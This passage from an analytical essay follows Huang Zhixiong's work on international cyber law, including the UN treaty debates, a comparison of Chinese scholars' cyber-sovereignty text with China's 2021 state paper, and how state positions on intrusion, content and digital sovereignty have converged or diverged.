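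He also sees a role for the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law. This is in tension with his distrust of custom. The commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which Huang relies on, never became a treaty, and courts use them largely as evidence of customary law. A similar text on cyberspace might strengthen the unwritten law that he wants treaties to replace. Unlike the Tallinn Manual, though, it would come from a commission that the General Assembly elects.

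Kubo Mačák, who wrote a paper with Huang in 2017, reached a related conclusion through different reasoning. In *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*, he describes a crisis in the law of cybersecurity. China and Russia had proposed treaties that few other states wanted, governments avoided committing themselves on disputed legal questions, and diplomats fell back on the vaguer word "norms". Others filled the gap, including Microsoft, which proposed its own norms, and the experts behind the Tallinn Manual.

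Mačák thinks states should return to the centre of law-making and sees the non-binding norms as an opportunity to do so, citing Antarctica and nuclear safety as precedents. Huang blames Western governments for steering custom to their advantage, whereas Mačák blames the reluctance of states in general. If Mačák is right, China could gain influence without waiting for a treaty by publishing its own detailed legal positions.

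### What became of the treaty proposals

The GGE merely noted the Code in paragraph 12 of its 2015 report, and the General Assembly never adopted it. The Assembly came closest to Huang's declaration with the list of principles in the Russian resolution of 2018. Western states voted against the resolution, so it did not express the broad agreement he had in mind.

Russia then proposed a treaty outright, presenting the second OEWG in 2023 with an updated concept for a UN convention on international information security. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored it, and Cuba joined them later. China did not co-sponsor it but spoke in its favour, as Gronke and Steinbrecher record. Iran and Pakistan also wanted a binding instrument. A large group, including the European Union, Japan and Australia, considered existing law sufficient. Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt saw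 no conflict between clarifying existing law and writing new law later.

Kastelic finds that this became one of the deepest divisions in the group's work on norms. Russia argued that voluntary norms only benefited states with advanced technology, while Cuba and Iran objected that too few states had helped write the 2015 list. In 2022 all members again accepted that new norms could be written while the old ones were carried out, but this did not settle which should come first.

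China's position was closest to Huang's in early 2025. Wang recommended turning the political commitments on state behaviour into a binding instrument negotiated by all states, and called Russia's draft "a good foundation". He also wanted worldwide rules on data security, possibly including data used by AI, and common standards for supply chains.

Wang and Huang differed widely, however, on the role of lawyers. Several states, including South Africa, Argentina and Vietnam, had suggested asking the International Law Commission for its views, much as Huang had in 2016. OEWG members mentioned the commission in their 2024 progress report as a possible source of expertise. Wang resisted calls to bring legal experts into the OEWG and to discuss hypothetical cases there. He said that such discussions belonged in law school classrooms, would burden developing countries and would reduce a political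 problem to a technical one. He did not reject work by the commission itself, but his remarks show little enthusiasm for Huang's more legal approach.

The consensus texts moved slightly towards the position of treaty supporters. Binding obligations were still a disputed proposal in 2021, but the agreed language in the 2023 progress report included them as a future possibility, and they remained in the agreed language in 2025. States did not agree to start negotiations or set a date for them.

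China's published remarks at the final session contain no call for a new treaty. In *Remarks by Mr.Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation* (2025), Wang described the existing framework, including the voluntary norms, as the "cornerstone" of international rules in cyberspace. He compared the UN talks to the review process of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because in both cases states had built a set of norms from scratch and now had to uphold it. His comparison leaves out the difference that matters most to Huang, which is that the treaty binds its parties and the cyber norms do not. But China had not dropped the idea of a new treaty. It joined Russia, Iran and eight other states in a statement on the final report, and Kastelic cites that statement as evidence that some governments expected the Global Mechanism to discuss a new legal regime.

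The UN did produce a treaty on cybercrime. Russia proposed the negotiations, and the General Assembly opened them by majority vote in 2019, over Western opposition. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote. China, Russia and the European Union were among those that signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

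The convention gave China and Russia the alternative to the Budapest Convention that Huang had described in 2016. It also showed that a majority can start treaty talks that a consensus body would have blocked, and that opponents may later accept the result. But like the Budapest Convention, it covers criminal offences and cooperation between police and courts. It doesn't limit what a state's military or intelligence services may do to another state's networks.

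## Sovereignty as a test of whether China and Western states are converging

In the last part of his 2016 article, Huang describes three trends in these disputes: states were forming rival camps, forums and rules were fragmenting, and positions were starting to converge. He thought the first two still dominated and convergence had barely begun.

Huang puts the United States and other developed Western countries in one camp, and emerging countries led by China and Russia in the other. He attributes the split to ideology and to competition over information networks, which he considers as important a source of power as land. An early clash came in 2010, when Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China. Western governments cited human rights law and world trade rules against China's regulation of the internet. China replied that it regulated the internet by law and in line with international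 practice.

Huang uses "fragmentation" to mean that no single body could clarify the rules. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet addresses and domain names, worked under an arrangement with the US Department of Commerce. Many developing countries wanted to give such tasks to the UN or another intergovernmental body, but Western governments refused. This complaint soon lost some of its force because the US government gave up its oversight of the domain name system in October 2016.

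Huang's evidence of convergence was weak. Both sides had begun to call for the rule of law in cyberspace, the United States in its 2011 strategy and a Chinese delegate at a China–US forum in 2013. China had also opened cyber dialogues with the United States, Britain and the European Union. But governments can agree that law should govern cyberspace while each expects the law to favour its own side.

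A year later he was more optimistic. Huang and Mačák (2017), in *Towards the International Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, compare Chinese and Western positions in five disputed areas:

- how to identify and develop international law;
- who should govern the internet;
- how sovereignty applies;
- the militarisation of cyberspace;
- the legality of cyber espionage.

They consider it inaccurate to divide China and the West into sharply opposed camps, and find a web of relationships and views with a general trend towards convergence, "even if modest in scope and velocity". This is a clear change from the two camps of 2016, though Huang wrote the paper with a colleague at a British university.

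Sovereignty is a good test of their finding, because China and several Western states have since published their legal views on it.

### From a scholarly text to a state paper

Huang wrote in 2016 that the content of cyber sovereignty still needed research, and he went on to organise much of that research. He edited *On Cyber Sovereignty*, a book by 12 contributors that came out of a state-funded project he led, according to Wuhan University's *The First Academic Work on Network Sovereignty Led by WHU was Published*. His university and two state research institutes also launched a series of papers called *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*. Version 1.0, from 2019, lists four rights and five principles but no separate duties.

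Huang convened the group of ten experts behind version 3.0, which appeared in Chinese and English on 28 September 2021. Nine worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the tenth was Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield. Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Visited the UK for Academic Exchanges* records that Tsagourias had invited Huang to lecture at Sheffield.

That December, China issued a paper for the OEWG, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. Much of the Chinese original matches version 3.0 word for word.

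| Passage | Version 3.0 (September 2021) | China's paper (December 2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Supreme authority at home and independence from outside, covering networks, users, conduct, data and information in a state's territory | Same, without the remark that this is a "natural extension" of state sovereignty |
| Right of independence | Choose its own path of development, model of governance and public policies | Identical |
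| Right of equality | Take part equally in international governance and rule-making | Identical |
| Right of jurisdiction | Legislate, administer and judge at home; reach conduct abroad that has a genuine and sufficient link to the state | Same, without the stated aim of keeping good order online |
| Right of defence | Build up its security and protect its interests by lawful means under the UN Charter | Identical |
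| Duty not to infringe | Do not enter another state's networks without permission; no surveillance, theft of secrets or sabotage | Identical |
| Duty not to interfere | Respect other states' survival, security and development, and how they keep order on their own networks; do not support separatists | Same, without the clause on how states keep order on their networks |
| Duty of due diligence | Do not knowingly let others use its territory or networks to harm another state's security and interests | Identical |
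| Duty to protect | Protect users' lawful rights; promote openness and freedom as well as order | Identical |
| Unauthorised entry | Breaches sovereignty and is an internationally wrongful act | Nearly identical |
| Four layers | Physical, logical, application and social, with state powers in each | Same list of powers |
| Disagreement between states | States define sovereignty differently and draw the line for a breach in different places | None |
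| Other states' views and practice | A survey, including Dutch, French, German, Finnish and New Zealand positions | None |

The scholars published the shared wording before China did. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* dates the state paper to December. A small change in the definition also links the state paper to version 3.0 in particular. Version 2.0, from 2020, gave states "supreme authority". Huang's group changed this to supreme authority "at home" in version 3.0, and China used the revised phrase.

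The match shows that the scholars and officials shared a text, but not who drafted it for whom. The scholars published the words first, but officials may have supplied language for the series or commented on drafts, and Huang had advised them for years. Government thinking also shaped the project from the start, since version 1.0 built on Xi Jinping's 2015 call for respect for cyber sovereignty.

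Huang's group had acknowledged that states differ, but argued that this did not affect the legal status of sovereignty. China left out the disagreement, which made the argument look more settled. The group kept the acknowledgment in version 4.0 (November 2023), two years after China had dropped it.

China also cut wording that would have favoured it as a government that censors the internet. The group had written that no state may interfere with another's right to maintain order on its own networks. China left this out of the duty not to interfere, but kept each state's right to choose its own model of governance.

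China's English translation also differs from the Chinese text. In Chinese, cyber sovereignty is a legally binding "principle and rule", as it is in version 3.0. In the English text that CCDCOE quotes, it is only a "legally binding principle". The difference matters because Western states disagree among themselves about whether sovereignty is a rule or only a principle. But China removes most of the ambiguity in the next sentence, where it states that violating sovereignty is a wrongful act under international law.

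### Is it unlawful just to break in?

In China's view, a state violates sovereignty as soon as its intelligence agency enters computers at another state's ministry without permission, even if the agency only copies some files and leaves everything working. The victim state can then demand that the other state stop and make amends.

Britain disagrees. Jeremy Wright, then its Attorney General, said in 2018 that sovereignty was a fundamental principle, but that he could not derive a specific rule for cyber operations from it beyond the ban on intervention. Intervention means coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Copying files is not coercion, so in Britain's view the agency has not broken international law, though it may well have committed a crime under the victim's own law.

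Huang's group cites several Western governments against this position. The Netherlands called sovereignty an independent and binding rule in 2019. In 2020, Finland described it as a primary rule and New Zealand described a standalone rule of territorial sovereignty. Germany called it "a legal norm in its own right" in 2021. The survey omits the British view, but it still shows that most of the Western governments it covers share China's basic position, and that Britain is further from the Netherlands on this point than China is.

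The states agree much less on what breaks the rule. New Zealand added in its 2020 paper that territorial sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorised intrusion, and Germany excluded operations with negligible effects. The group quotes neither qualification. Norway, added to the survey in version 4.0, mentions physical damage, loss of function and interference with the work of government. Copying files might involve none of these.

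France comes closest to China, holding that unauthorised entry into French systems may be at least a breach of sovereignty. Brazil takes a similar view of intercepting telecommunications. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position under which unauthorised entry is unlawful even if it causes no harm. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, presents this as a rejection of the Tallinn Manual's more relative approach to sovereignty. *Legal powerplay in cyberspace* (2024), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, distinguishes disagreements within the democratic and authoritarian blocs from those between them. Huang and Mačák were right to doubt that states formed two neat camps on unauthorised entry.

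The group's claim that disagreement does not affect the rule's status is only partly convincing. Lawyers can disagree about what counts as self-defence without doubting that the right exists. But a customary rule covers only what states generally accept, and a rule against wrecking another state's networks has much broader support than a rule against entering them.

Huang is also less cautious about sovereignty than he was about self-defence. In 2016 he urged restraint because there was little state practice, and faulted the Tallinn experts for presenting new rules as customary law. Five years later his group declared unauthorised entry unlawful based on a few official statements, some of which did not go that far. The experts on the second Tallinn Manual, including Huang, had not agreed that an intrusion without damage breaches sovereignty.

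The argument became partly circular in version 4.0, which cites China's 2021 paper as evidence that states regard sovereignty as binding. This is legitimate, because an official statement is evidence of what a government considers law, whoever first wrote the words. But the 2021 paper is evidence of only one state's view, China's, and does not independently confirm the scholars' reading.

The strict rule settles a question about spying that Huang had left open. He had argued that the law does not separate economic espionage from other kinds. His group and China then treated surveillance and theft of secrets through other states' networks as unlawful in general, which would cover the American operations that Snowden disclosed. Western governments have repeatedly accused China of breaking into their networks. China denies it, but if they are right, China has been violating the rule it asserts.

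### Control over content and data

China and Western states agree even less once sovereignty covers what people read and write. Huang's group divides cyberspace into four layers. In the physical layer, a state governs cables and telecommunications services in its territory. In the logical layer, it sets technical standards while keeping the internet compatible. In the social layer, it regulates users and platforms. Few governments would object to most of these powers.

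The application layer, which covers software and information, is more contentious. The Chinese text allows a state to manage and "guide" the flow of information, restrict material that harms public order, and stop foreign organisations from spreading distorted facts that endanger its security. The English translation of version 3.0 is milder. It omits the reference to guiding information, requires the state to follow international as well as national law when it regulates content, and applies the passage on foreign organisations only to content that "seriously damages" security and public interests. China kept the broader wording in its Chinese-language paper for the OEWG.

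China does not mention human rights in that paper. It promises to protect users' lawful rights and promote openness, but a government can narrow lawful rights by changing its laws. The scholars mention human rights only when quoting a 2016 declaration by the BRICS countries. Huang had accepted in 2016 that human rights law on free expression applies online, and the 2015 Code of Conduct included limits on censorship from a UN treaty, so neither source supports unlimited power over content.

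If a Western government paid for software that let people in China read blocked news sites, China could argue that this undermined its exclusive sovereign rights. China's paper lists undermining those rights as a separate way of violating sovereignty, so the argument would apply even if the software damaged nothing. The Western government would answer that people have a right to receive information across borders. Both governments could accept that sovereignty is binding and still disagree about whether the funding violated it.

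China and Western states also understand interference differently. Under the traditional rule, interference becomes unlawful intervention when it is coercive, but China's passage on non-interference does not mention coercion. Seppänen and Smith (2025) argue in *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* that China promotes a new and distinctive approach, and they question whether lawyers should dismiss its complaints about Western interference as merely cynical. If they are right, the disagreement over content reflects China's different view of the law as well as its government's wish to protect itself from criticism.

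*Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) still describes rival camps, with China and Russia favouring strict national control and Western countries favouring an open, global internet. This division fits the dispute over content better than the dispute over intrusion, on which France and Britain disagree. Western governments also regulate online content, but they accept, at least in principle, that human rights law limits what they may block.

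Access to data stored abroad is another area of disagreement. The United States can order companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data they store in other countries. Version 4.0 maintains that no state may directly require companies or individuals to hand over data stored in another country unless that country's law permits it, and it calls the frequent use of "long-arm jurisdiction" a form of cyber hegemony. Yet it also gives states jurisdiction over some conduct abroad, and cites the extraterritorial reach of the EU's data protection law as an exercise of sovereignty. Its objection must therefore be to excessive jurisdiction, and its test of a genuine and sufficient link leaves much room for argument about what is excessive.

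### "Digital sovereignty"

In 2021, Huang's group attributed the idea of "digital sovereignty" to the European Union. The European Parliament's research service had defined the term the year before as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. The definition covered protective measures as well as support for European innovation, including through cooperation with foreign companies.

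Chinese scholars also took up the term. Liao Fan (2024), in *数字主权与全球数字治理* ("Digital Sovereignty and Global Digital Governance"), treats it as a combination of cyber sovereignty and data sovereignty. Liao sees common ground with the EU, but warns that misusing the concept could lead to excessive regulation and speed up the West's separation from China's digital economy. Liao therefore advises China to keep its version defensive.

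At a seminar in Beijing on 3 September 2024, Huang argued in more general terms that the internet's long-term prosperity depends on governance by rules, and that countries should keep improving those rules through wide consultation (China Daily, *Huang Zhixiong*, 2024). This is consistent with his earlier work, but it does not show whether he still saw convergence with the West.

When China adopted the term in its July 2026 position paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented digital sovereignty as a principle China was putting forward. This overstates China's role, given that Huang's group had credited the Europeans.

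The full text of *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) does not legally define the new term. It states that every country has the right to choose its own path of technological development, including in AI, and its own AI technologies, products and services, and that no country should have to take sides. China had already claimed a right to choose a path of cyber development in 2021, so the main addition is the choice of products and suppliers.

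China also asks states to write rules that keep pace with new technology, but does not specify a treaty. It wants global standards for testing the risks of large AI models and common principles for moving data across borders. It accepts a role for all interested parties in internet governance, one of the five areas in the 2017 comparison, but insists that governments lead and that private companies do not replace them.

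Academics other than Huang welcomed the paper in China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). One of them, Xin Yanyan of a research centre at Fudan University, said its practical value lay in dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers, a reference to American controls on selected advanced technologies. She also argued that efforts to align AI with human values should respect cultural differences.

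The Chinese and European ideas now overlap considerably, since both are about a state's freedom to decide which technology it depends on. That freedom includes rejecting suppliers, so a European government that excludes Chinese equipment from its networks for fear of spying can say it is exercising digital sovereignty. China, which in the same paper opposes "over-securitization" and exclusionary arrangements, would probably call this discrimination.
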